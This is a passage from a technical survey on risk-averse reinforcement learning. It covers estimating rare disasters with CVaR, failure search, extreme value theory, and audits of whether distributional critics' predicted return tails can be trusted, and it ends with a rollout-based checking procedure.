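| Values that depend on the stock | Single steps, and the reward collected so far | Best static CVaR, up to the grid error, in small tasks |

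The first guarantee covers only the policies the designer allows, and these usually ignore past rewards. Luo and Delage chose this restriction because such policies are simpler to learn.

Policy gradients also make poor use of rare events. The basic method discards each batch after one update, so a wreck affects the policy only once, while a critic with stored experience can learn from the same wreck many times. None of the 2025–2026 tests included a disaster nearly as rare as the one on the shortcut. The guard in the continuous maze appeared in a fifth of episodes, and most of the other risks were random rewards that the agent met whenever it entered a particular area. The rarest event in these studies was a surge in demand on a group of servers, which occurred about once in 72 episodes in a 2022 test by Greenberg and colleagues, but the sampler in that test could make surges more frequent.

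## Finding and measuring disasters that are rare in the data

A designer worried about disasters that hardly ever occur in the training data has to find the states and actions that can lead to them, and separately estimate how likely and how bad they would be. A tester who steers a simulated robot into a wreck has found a way to cause a disaster but does not yet know its probability, which could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

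### Reading a learned distribution state by state

A distributional critic predicts a return distribution for every state and action, and a designer can search these distributions for two signs of danger. These are a second cluster of very low returns, far from the rest, and a wide gap between the mean and the CVaR.

Suppose that one shortcut trip in 50 leads over a damaged bridge, and one crossing in 20 wrecks the robot. At the fork, the cluster at −1000 has probability 0.1%, the mean is −1 and the CVaR at α = 0.01 is −100. On the bridge, the cluster has probability 5%, the mean is −50 and the CVaR is −1000. The probability of a wreck before a step is the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each outcome of the step is, so a designer can follow the cluster forward from the fork and look for where its probability jumps.

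The gap between mean and CVaR is a weaker sign, since ordinary noise widens it too. For rare failures it also adds nothing to the mean, as Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. If the probability of getting less than the best possible return is below α, then

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × best return) / α

For the shortcut at α = 0.01, this is (−1 − 0)/0.01 = −100. A loss of 100 on one trip in every hundred would also give −100. The result shows how bad the disaster is only if α is no larger than the disaster's probability, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The cluster shows both the disaster's probability and its size.

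Both signs appear only if the critic has learned from some disasters. In 3,000 shortcut trips, the robot would cross the bridge about 60 times and be wrecked about 3 times. If a simulator can start from any state, just 60 runs that begin on the bridge would also produce about 3 wrecks. Bourigault and colleagues ask how to divide a limited number of such runs among states and actions to estimate a policy's CVaR as accurately as possible.

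One method first samples every state–action pair equally often in a small pilot, fits a model to the outcomes, and uses it to compute how much each observed outcome of a pair shifts the CVaR estimate. The standard deviation σ of these shifts is the pair's tail influence. With n runs, a pair adds about σ²/n to the variance of the CVaR estimate, so the total variance is smallest when each pair receives runs in proportion to its σ. A high σ means that chance at that pair affects how bad the worst episodes are. A pair that always leads to a wreck has a σ of zero, so σ does not measure danger itself.

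On a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff, the method's squared error was 41% lower than when runs followed the policy's estimated visits, and 76% lower than with complete episodes of the same total length. α was 0.1, so the tail was not very rare. The method's weak point is that the pilot can miss a rare outcome, in which case the pair looks harmless and receives few further runs. In a test with six language models that repeatedly reviewed their answers to exam questions, the method did worse than an equal division of runs for two of them. Bourigault and colleagues then averaged its shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair, which cut the error to 6–9% of the error with equal division.

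### Searching simulations for failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for failures by choosing an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the pose of a humanoid robot. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from these conditions. They then drew many random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

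The predictor is hard to train when failures are very rare. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from that training, when earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. The predictor receives the stage of training as an input, so it can learn from the weaker agents which starting conditions are difficult and apply this to the final agent. It can still be useful even if it badly misjudges the final agent's overall failure rate, because the search depends only on how it ranks the starting conditions.

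In the driving task, the search found a crash after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. That was 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. It typically needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, but it found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle exactly those conditions.

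The humanoid agent had a distributional critic of its own, but Uesato and colleagues relied on a separate predictor trained on failures alone.

The search works only if some starts are much more dangerous than others. If a shortcut trip has the same 0.1% risk from every start, a search guided by even a perfect predictor will still take 1,000 trips on average to find a wreck. The search also relies on the final agent failing in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when those failures look nothing alike.

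### How many episodes a rare event takes

The chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once in N independent episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once in N episodes reaches 95% when N is about 3/p. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes. The humanoid's falls take about 330,000, more than its entire training. Uesato and colleagues describe a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing would need at least 100 million miles to give reasonable confidence that the car is worth deploying, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

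One wreck is too few to estimate the probability of a wreck precisely. If it occurs in 3,000 trips, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate requires about 100 wrecks, which would take about 100,000 trips if the true probability were 1 in 1,000.

A failure predictor can also reduce these numbers. Uesato and colleagues oversample dangerous starts and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate, as Greenberg and colleagues do when they make training conditions harder. If a start has the usual probability P and a failure probability f, the estimate of the failure rate has the lowest variance when testers draw that start in proportion to P × √f. Suppose 1% of trips start on ice and fail with probability 0.09, and all others fail with probability 0.0001. Testers should then oversample ice by a factor of √0.09/√0.0001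 = 30 relative to other starts. This raises its share from 1% to 23% and gives an equally accurate estimate with about a sixth of the episodes.

The experiments measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of 3 in 95% of attempts. Using the predictor reduced the number from 11,000 with random testing to 750 for driving, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. When Uesato and colleagues used random testing to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents, 36 had not fallen by the end, so the test could not rank those 36.

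### Extreme value theory

All these counts treat a near miss the same as any other episode without a disaster. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the sizes of fairly large losses to estimate very large ones. In this part, losses are positive numbers, and α is still the fraction of outcomes in the tail.

The method is known as peaks over threshold. Choose a threshold u, and for every loss above it record the excess, which is the loss minus u. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan states that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses come closer and closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. Under this distribution, an excess is larger than y with probability

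(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), so the probability of larger losses falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, and a larger ξ slows it further.

The next step is to fit ξ and σ to the excesses. A simple way is to match their mean m and variance s²:

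ξ = ½ × (1 − m²/s²)

σ = m × (1 − ξ)

This works only for shapes below ½, because the variance is infinite from there on.

Finally, let p be the fraction of losses above u. A loss exceeds u + y with probability p × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to α and solving for y gives

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

Beyond the VaR, the excesses again follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape, and adding their mean gives

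CVaR = u + (VaR − u + σ) / (1 − ξ)

Both formulas apply only when α is smaller than p. With u = 0, p = 1, a shape of 0.4 and a scale of 2, VaR is about 26.5 and CVaR about 47.6 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.001, they rise to about 74 and 127. The table keeps the scale at 2 and varies the shape.

| Shape ξ | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.01 | VaR, α = 0.001 | CVaR, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
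| 0.2 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 0.4 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 127 |
| 0.6 | 49.5 | 129 | 207 | 522 |
| 0.8 | 97.0 | 495 | 625 | 3,137 |
| 1 | 198 | infinite | 1,998 | infinite |

At ξ = 1, a loss ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of losses, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, then adds about the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the mean of the tail is infinite even though every quantile is finite. An estimated shape near 1 therefore makes the CVaR estimate extremely large, and programs that use the method usually cap the estimated shape.

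If the model is right, fitting it can make the estimate considerably more precise. With 2,000 losses drawn from the distribution with shape 0.4, an estimate of the VaR at α = 0.001 read directly from the sample depends on about two observations and has a standard error of roughly 20. A maximum-likelihood fit to all 2,000 losses reduces the standard error to roughly 10.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold u. If it is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that do not follow the limiting distribution, so the extrapolation uses the wrong curve. Raising it too far leaves few excesses to fit. Out of 2,000 losses, a threshold at the 80% quantile leaves 400 and one at the 99% quantile leaves 20. For a true shape of 0.4, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.07 with 400 excesses and 0.3 with 20. Changing the shape from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to quadruple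 the CVaR at α = 0.001 in the table.

### Training a policy on the extrapolated tail

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses this estimate to train a policy. Its method, POTPG, runs a batch of episodes, fits the tail of the total costs and computes the CVaR with the formula. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, reruns the batch with the same random numbers and threshold, and recomputes the CVaR. The difference between the two CVaRs shows which way to move that parameter.

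Training repeats the fit too many times for a person to pick each threshold by eye. POTPG tries 20 candidates between the 79% and 98% quantiles and tests how well the generalised Pareto distribution fits the excesses over each. It aims for the lowest threshold above which the test finds no poor fit. If no candidate is acceptable, it uses the plain average of the worst losses instead.

In the first experiment, the costs followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly. This is the ideal case for POTPG, which assumes that the tail has this form. The shape parameter was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and a single policy parameter controlled the scale. At α = 0.002, only 4 of the 2,000 episodes in a batch lay in the tail. POTPG approached the best policy parameter faster than the same algorithm with the plain average, and its lead was larger at higher shape values.

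The second experiment tested hedging, which means trading to offset a possible loss. A bank had sold a stock option and had to decide how much of one component of its risk to remove when protection was expensive. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 simulated paths, the plain average depends on one path. POTPG had much lower errors, and its lead was larger with 1,000 paths than with 10,000. Neither method settled exactly on the best choice, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias of both estimates in small samples.

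POTPG needs an extra batch for every policy parameter, which rules out neural networks with thousands of parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (October 2026) removes this requirement. The fitted shape and scale are simple functions of the excesses, so a program can differentiate the CVaR formula with respect to all network parameters at once if it holds the threshold fixed during each update.

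They tested the method on a seller of an option that gives its holder the right to buy a stock at 140 at the end of 63 trading days. The stock starts at 100 and occasionally jumps, usually upwards. The option usually expires worthless, but the seller owes a lot after a large upward jump. Two otherwise identical networks learned to limit the seller's losses, one with the extrapolated CVaR at α = 0.001 and the other with the plain average. Over four training runs, the network using the extrapolated CVaR improved faster and more consistently at the start. After about 20 passes through the data, the two had similar CVaRs on validation data.

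Pérez Mendoza and Godin then compared the hedging errors on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the highest option payoffs. A positive error is a loss.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths: plain average | Ordinary paths: extrapolated | Extreme paths: plain average | Extreme paths: extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
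| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On ordinary paths the policies did equally well. On extreme paths the extrapolated version's mean loss was 43% lower, and it also did better with each of four training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. These paths are so rare that the improvement changes the overall mean by less than 0.01, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that it should not be read as a 43% cut in risk under the original market distribution. CVaR averages a policy's losses over the 0.1% of paths where it loses most, which are not necessarily the 0.1% with the highest payoffs, and the two methods had ended up close on CVaR.

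The extreme paths came from the same market model as the training paths, and even the smallest training set would have included about 50 of them. The experiment therefore shows that the fit made better use of a few examples of a known risk. It does not test how the fit performs when the market behaves in ways the model leaves out.

### Building the tail into the critic

Other methods put the generalised Pareto distribution inside a distributional critic. *EX-DRL*, by Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues (2024), adds it to a quantile critic. In each next state, the agent uses the critic's 5% quantile as the threshold. A second network outputs the distribution's shape and scale for returns below that threshold, and the agent fits these parameters to the critic's lowest quantiles. To update the critic, the agent draws many returns from the fitted tail and others from the remaining 95%, adds the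 reward, and trains the critic on the results with the quantile loss. The second network keeps the shape between 0 and 1 so that the CVaR stays finite.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simulated trading desk that hedges options for 30 days. The table gives profits at a high volatility of 0.5. The VaR uses the same α as the agent's training.

| Trained to maximise | Mean, plain critic | Mean, EX-DRL | VaR, plain critic | VaR, EX-DRL |
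|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α = 0.05 | −5.10 | −4.67 | −9.86 | −9.51 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −5.22 | −5.07 | −10.66 | −9.68 |
| VaR, α = 0.01 | −5.08 | −5.00 | −14.47 | −12.66 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −5.25 | −5.35 | −14.58 | −13.00 |

The VaR improved in every row, with larger improvements at α = 0.01. The plain critic did slightly better at volatilities of 0.1 and 0.4, which Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute to using the same 5% threshold throughout. The simulated stock price moved without jumps, so the experiment tested fairly ordinary losses.

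The gain may not come from a more accurate tail. The agent fits the tail to quantiles that the critic has already learned, so the extra draws smooth the critic's estimates but add no new observations of large losses. The printed loss function also averages the tail draws and the other draws separately and then adds the two averages, which gives the worst 5% of returns as much weight as the other 95%. If the code does the same, the critic overestimates the risk, and some of the agent's caution may come from this error.

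The choice of threshold can matter a lot, as it did for an earlier critic of this kind. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot that risked a penalty whenever it exceeded a speed limit. With the threshold at the 96% quantile of losses, the robot exceeded the limit in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three agents without the tail model. With the threshold at the 90% quantile, it exceeded the limit in 35% of steps. The penalties, which the paper describes as very rare, occurred in 5% of the steps above the limit.

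Somavaji NS and colleagues also argue mathematically that the tail model reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. For the 99.9% quantile and a threshold at the 96% quantile, their formulas imply a reduction by a factor of about 26. But the formulas assume that both estimates use the same number of samples, when the tail model can use only the 4% that lie above the threshold. Correcting for this leaves almost no reduction. The gain comes instead from describing the tail with only two numbers, an effect the formulas don't include.

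Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent must keep a high quantile of its total cost below a limit, and it estimates that quantile from a fitted tail. It stayed within the limit with as few as 10 samples per fit in one navigation task, but needed more than 20 in another. Such small samples cannot determine the tail's shape precisely, so a rough safety margin was enough in these tasks. They set the threshold at the mean cost, far lower than the theorem calls for, and they note that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from normal ones.

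### Disasters of a different kind

Extrapolation assumes that disasters are larger versions of the losses in the data. This is true of larger market jumps, but a robot's wreck may not be a larger version of its usual delays. Suppose the losses from delays follow the distribution with shape 0.4 and scale 2, but one trip in 1,000 instead ends in a wreck, with a loss of 1,000. A sample of 500 trips has a 61% chance of including no wreck. In that case, even a perfect fit to the delays would give a CVaR of 127 at α = 0.001, when the true value is about 1,000. It would also give a probability of less than two in a million for a loss of 1,000 or more, when the true probability is one in a thousand.

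The fit is still poor when the data include one wreck. If the other 499 losses are typical, matching the mean and variance gives a shape of 0.49 and a CVaR of about 320, because a smooth curve spreads the wreck's probability over losses between 20 and 1000 that rarely or never happen. A separate cluster at −1000 describes this risk better, and counting wrecks is enough to estimate its probability.

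If the data contains no wreck, neither approach reveals the danger. Failure search can produce one in a simulator, but only if someone thought to include the damaged bridge.

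## Whether the predicted tails can be trusted

A cautious agent that chooses by CVaR relies on its critic's return distributions being right, and so does a designer who searches them for clusters of very low returns. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested the distributions by replaying games thousands of times from the same moment. Most of the strongest risk trade-offs the agents predicted did not exist. But the same kinds of critics can learn risk quite accurately on small problems with known answers.

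### How the audit worked

Prasad looked for states in which the predicted distributions of the agent's two best actions cross, so that one action is better at some quantile levels and the other is better at the rest. If the distributions do not cross, every risk measure that satisfies monotonicity ranks the two actions the same way, and caution makes no difference. The size of a trade-off is its excess:

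excess = Wasserstein distance − |difference in means|

The excess is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every level. For the robot's shortcut and detour, the Wasserstein distance is 2.996 and the means differ by 1, so the excess is 1.996.

The agents played three simplified Atari games from MinAtar: Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. Objects appear at random, and 10% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Prasad trained 15 agents with QR-DQN, nine with C51 and nine with IQN. For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted excess, and tested 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.

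To find the true distributions, Prasad restarted saved copies of the game, forced one of the two actions, and let the agent play on as usual. Prasad ran 2,000 of these replays, or rollouts, for each action. A prediction counted as refuted if it was clearly larger than the measured excess, allowing for sampling error. A trade-off counted as confirmed if the measured excess was larger than the chance differences between two halves of the same action's returns. Many predictions were neither refuted nor confirmed. A correction for testing many states limited the expected share of false findings to 10%.

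### What the replays showed

The table gives the share of predictions in the top 2% that the replays refuted.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

With results pooled by game and critic, the replays did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 tested states, and the correlation between predicted and measured excess was between −0.11 and 0.08. In a fifth of the top Breakout states for QR-DQN, every possible future gave the same return, so all of the predicted spread came from the training process.

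One objection is that these games may contain few real trade-offs to confirm. Prasad accepts this, but points out that the critics still predicted large trade-offs where none existed. A further test randomly shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its tested states. The replays would then have refuted 81% of the strongest predictions, compared with 79% without shuffling, so the critics did no better than chance at matching their strongest predictions to the right states. This is good evidence of false alarms, but weaker evidence of how the critics would handle a real danger.

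Prasad therefore ran the same test on a task with known risks. In a corridor of ten steps, the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a fair gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus an amount the agent can see. The replays confirmed a trade-off in 97% of the tested states, and the correlation between predicted and measured excess was 0.92. With smaller gambles, the critic still ranked the trade-offs well, but its average predicted excess was only about a fifth to a half of the true value.

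Prasad also compared choosing the action with the higher learned CVaR to choosing the one with the higher learned mean. Among the MinAtar states with the strongest predictions, the comparison used only those where the true CVaRs clearly differed. The table shows how often each method chose the truly safer action at α = 0.1.

| Critic | Breakout: CVaR | Breakout: mean | Seaquest: CVaR | Seaquest: mean | Asterix: CVaR | Asterix: mean |
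|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% | 44% | 34% | 63% | 52% | 48% |
| C51 | 65% | 71% | 28% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| IQN | 79% | 42% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 73% |

Choosing by the learned CVaR worked well in Breakout for two of the three critics. In Seaquest, QR-DQN's choices were worse than random ones, with an average loss in CVaR of 0.65, compared with 0.30 when choosing by the mean. A user could not have known this from the predictions. Prasad tried to identify the false predictions from 13 features of the predicted distributions, but this worked no better than using the size of the predicted trade-off alone.

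The problem also appeared in a QR-DQN agent that other developers had trained on full Atari Breakout. The replays refuted all 14 of its strongest predictions. That agent had trained without randomly repeated actions, so its predictions could not reflect the randomness in the test. In full Atari Seaquest, most of the predicted trade-offs were too small to refute.

### Attempts to repair the critics

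Predictions did not become more reliable as the agents played better. In Breakout, the share of predictions that were refuted stayed between 81% and 88% from 500,000 to 3 million training steps, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. When Prasad showed the same states to agents trained with different random seeds, they typically reproduced only about 4% of the size of a top prediction.

Prasad then tried two changes to QR-DQN's training. One agent used CVaR at α = 0.25 both to choose actions and to compute its training targets. The other was an ensemble that averaged the quantiles of five critics trained on the same experience. The table compares both agents with a single member of the ensemble.

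| Agent | Refuted, Breakout | Refuted, Seaquest | Refuted, Asterix | Correlation with true excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single member | 95% | 100% | 95% | −0.12 to −0.05 |
| Trained on CVaR | 98% | 95% | 88% | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Five-member ensemble | 81% | 98% | 57% | −0.11 to 0.14 |

Training on CVaR did not make the risk predictions more reliable. Averaging removed some false alarms in two games, and the replays confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, but the correlations stayed close to zero.

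The third repair was recalibration, in which Prasad used some of the tested states to fit the best increasing curve from predicted to measured excess, then applied it to the others. In the corridor, this kept at least 98% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, it shrank the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size and left no real trade-off predicted. Prasad concludes that the critics lack the necessary information, rather than merely exaggerating. But we would expect the same result if the games contain almost no real trade-offs, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

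To find out whether the networks were too limited, Prasad trained them further on the returns from the replays. Their average Wasserstein error fell from 2.11 to 0.45 in the states used for this training, and from 2.13 to 1.12 in other states. The same network can therefore represent the true distributions, which suggests that the errors come from the way agents normally learn. But the share of refuted predictions in the other states rose from 25% to 33%. The excess is a small difference between two predicted distributions, and about 24 training states per agent were not enough for the networks to predict it accurately in other states.

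### Evidence that critics can learn tails

Besides the corridor, another success was the machine-replacement problem used to compare flow critics, where C51 closely predicted the worst 10% of returns. The convergence proof for quantile learning by Rowland and colleagues also includes a tighter error bound for tasks in which nothing random happens after the first k steps. This bound is the general bound multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 and k = 10 it is about a tenth as large.

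Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how precise learned quantiles can be under good conditions. Their policy is fixed, the task has a limited number of states and actions, and a simulator supplies n samples of the reward and next state for every state and action. The method builds a model from these samples and updates m quantiles per state until they settle. With probability at least 1 − δ, no quantile in any of the S states is further from its target than

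C × √(m × log(6Sm/δ) / n)

The target is the value the method would reach if it knew all the probabilities, and C depends on the task. With twice as many quantiles, the method needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. Because the bound holds for every quantile, it also limits the error of any CVaR computed by averaging the lowest quantiles, without the factor of 1/α that appears in bounds based on the average error.

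However, their assumptions rule out rare, isolated disasters. Every reward must have a continuous density and be able to take any value in its range, and the shortcut does not meet this requirement. The constant C also grows when the density of returns is low, as it often is in a tail.

Cheng and colleagues also derived confidence intervals for the mean of any smooth function of the return:

estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√n

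Here σ combines the sampling noise in the quantiles with the way an error in one quantile affects the others through the Bellman update. In a test with two states and 1,000 repetitions per setting, intervals designed to contain the right value 95% of the time did so 83–86% of the time with n = 10 and 93–95% with n = 100. The test function did not focus on the tail. The proof also guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes. With 20 quantiles, its error bound becomes informative only at about 8 × 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Extending the intervals to recorded data without a simulator, or to agents that learn as they act, is still an open problem.

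Tail quantiles are harder to estimate than central ones even without a Bellman update. With N independent returns, the standard error of the quantile at level τ is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/N) / density of returns at that quantile

For 10,000 returns sampled from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.013 at the median, 0.037 at the 1% quantile and 0.094 at the 0.1% quantile.

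In *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show that such errors can change even a risk-neutral agent's decision. In their example, two actions have skewed returns with means of 1.2 and 1. Quantile learning captured the tails poorly, underestimated the better action and overestimated the worse one, and therefore chose the worse one. They distinguish three sources of error: the limited number of quantiles, the limited sample of transitions, and imperfect fitting to the targets. Only the first goes away as the number of quantiles grows.

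### Why both results can be true

The theory and the audit describe different ways of learning. Cheng and colleagues use fresh samples, one fixed policy and separate numbers for each state. A game-playing agent trains one network on targets that include the network's own predictions, and its policy keeps changing. If the agent starts to prefer a different action late in the game, the correct distributions for earlier states change too, and its predictions for those states may lag behind. An update for one state also changes the predictions for states that look similar. These effects can add spread to the predicted distributions that doesn't come from the game itself.

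They don't always ruin the predictions, since the corridor agents learned in the same way. But the corridor's gambles were visible and all uncertainty ended within ten steps, while the real trade-offs in MinAtar were so small that training errors could easily outweigh them. Ranking 2,000 states by predicted excess then picked out the largest errors. A designer who searches a critic's predictions for the most dangerous-looking states is ranking them in the same way and should expect many false alarms.

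Neither body of evidence covers very rare disasters. The critics in the audit used 51 quantiles, the lowest at about 1%. Even 2,000 replays of the shortcut would have a 14% chance of including no wreck. Prasad also did not test robot-control agents, agents trained on recorded data, or newer critics designed for calibration, such as the one in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024).

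### Narrow predictions where data are missing

A narrow predicted distribution may only reflect a lack of data. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) tried to separate uncertainty due to limited data from randomness in the returns by combining a distributional critic with approximate Bayesian inference, which estimates how uncertain the network's parameters are.

Gaps in the data are a particular problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. To update its critic, the agent needs predictions for actions that may not appear in that data. The network has to extrapolate these predictions, and the Bellman update passes their errors on to other states. Making the agent cautious by maximising CVaR gives little protection, because the agent then favours actions whose worst outcomes the network predicts to be better than they are.

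A driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows the effect of too little data. Agents plan a route from recorded data that covers ordinary places well but includes a hazard on the short route only k times. An agent that applied CVaR to the single best estimate of the probabilities was unsafe when k was small. Another agent used a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data, and avoided the short route even before the data contained a crash. With enough data to know the crash probability, both agents avoided the short route.

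After k harmless shortcuts, one could treat every disaster probability up to 3/k, roughly the 95% upper limit, as plausible for the robot. After 1,000 harmless trips, the limit is 0.3%, and the worst plausible CVaR at α = 0.01 is −300. The robot would choose the detour, which has a certain return of −2, until it had data on about 150,000 harmless shortcuts. This works only if the designer already suspects that a loss of 1000 is possible.

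Ensembles can estimate ignorance with less computation. Critics that start from different random weights should make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce, but they can also all make the same mistake. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan argue that the projection step strongly influences what a network predicts in unfamiliar states, so they combine critics that use different projections. In Prasad's audit, disagreement between agents with different seeds was no better than chance at identifying which of the strongest predictions were refuted.

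### Pessimism in offline learning

The usual offline remedy is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that changes the Bellman update to

Q(s,a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s,a)

The penalty Γ(s,a) is larger when the data contain less information about action a in state s. This keeps the agent close to behavior the data support, though it may miss a good action that rarely appears in them. A cautious offline agent needs this penalty as well as risk aversion, because risk aversion accounts for known randomness but not for ignorance due to limited data.

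*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, the first agent to combine offline learning with risk aversion. Its critic is like IQN's. One network learns to imitate the actions in the data, and a second adds a small adjustment that raises the CVaR. This keeps the agent near actions for which the critic has data, without an explicit penalty. O-RAAC maximises CVaR separately in each state, so it may not find the policy with the best CVaR for the whole episode.

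Urpí and colleagues tested a version without the imitation part on a simulated car that risked a large penalty for driving fast. This agent never entered the risky speed range. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 and its mean return were both 48.0, while a risk-neutral agent had a CVaR of 15.6 and a mean return of 79.8. A risk-averse agent that assumed bell-shaped returns drove like the risk-neutral one and had a CVaR of 15.8.

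Only a few successors exist, according to Moghimi and Ku. One, CODAC (2021), adds a distributional critic to a pessimistic offline method that lowers the predicted returns of actions missing from the data. A model-based method by Rigter and colleagues (2023) optimises nested risk, but errors in a learned model can build up over many steps. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the pessimism between quantiles. On a simulated benchmark, its agent learned more stably than CODAC and performed better at the end of training. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces ensemble pessimism with sets of plausible Q-values, but leaves risk-averse objectives to future work.

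For tasks with a single decision, *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives one framework for many risk measures, including CVaR. It relies on a limit on how much a small error in the cumulative probabilities can change the risk score when rewards are bounded. For CVaR, the limit is the error in the probabilities times the range of returns, divided by α. With 1,000 observed trips, a standard 95% band for the cumulative probabilities allows an error of about 0.043. With returns between −1000 and 0 and α = 0.01, a penalty based on this limit alone would be about 4,300, more than four times the worst possible loss. So a general-purpose penalty can be far too large to help with rare events.

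### Checking a prediction with fresh rollouts

A designer who can only run ordinary episodes can still check a critic's calibration. If the critic is calibrated, about 5% of actual returns should fall below its predicted 5% quantile, and likewise for the other levels. With one state from each of 1,000 episodes, that means about 36 to 64 returns. Passing this test isn't enough to trust the critic's comparison between two actions, because its errors in different states can cancel out.

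A simulator that can restart from a saved state allows a direct test of the predicted tails, and the test can be inexpensive. Training and testing Prasad's MinAtar agents, including the corridor tests, cost less than $9 in computing. The steps below follow Prasad's audit, with some additions for rare disasters.

1. **Write down the prediction first.** Specify the state, the actions, the discount factor, the risk measure and α. For example, the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.01 is at least 50 below the detour's. After the first action, the rollouts must follow the policy whose returns the critic is supposed to predict.

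2. **Choose the states.** Include those with the most alarming predictions and a random sample of the others. The random sample can reveal dangers that the critic has missed.

3. **Choose the number of rollouts.** With 2,000 rollouts, 200 returns fall in the tail at α = 0.1, but only 2 at α = 0.001. Ruling out a disaster of probability p takes about 3/p rollouts, as in ordinary testing.

4. **Give every restarted copy a new random seed.** Prasad's first audit copied the game's random number generator along with the game, so all the rollouts repeated the same future and every predicted risk looked false. If the agent sees only part of the state, use several saved copies that look the same to it.

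5. **Measure the noise.** Split the returns of a single action randomly into two halves, compute the difference in risk between them, and repeat this about 200 times. In one Breakout state, two samples of 200 returns from the same distribution had an average excess of 0.07, although the true value was zero. An early version of the audit used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and wrongly confirmed two thirds of the predictions.

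6. **Compare the prediction with the measurement.** Resample the returns with replacement to get a confidence interval for the measured difference, and correct for the number of states tested. If the rollouts contain no disaster, resampling cannot produce one either, so use 3/N as the upper limit on its probability after N rollouts. If the interval is too wide to decide, run more rollouts.

7. **Run the same test on a task with known risks.** A corridor with gambles of different sizes shows how small a difference the test can detect.

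8. **Repeat the test after retraining.** A new training run can produce different errors, even if the agent's average score stays the same.

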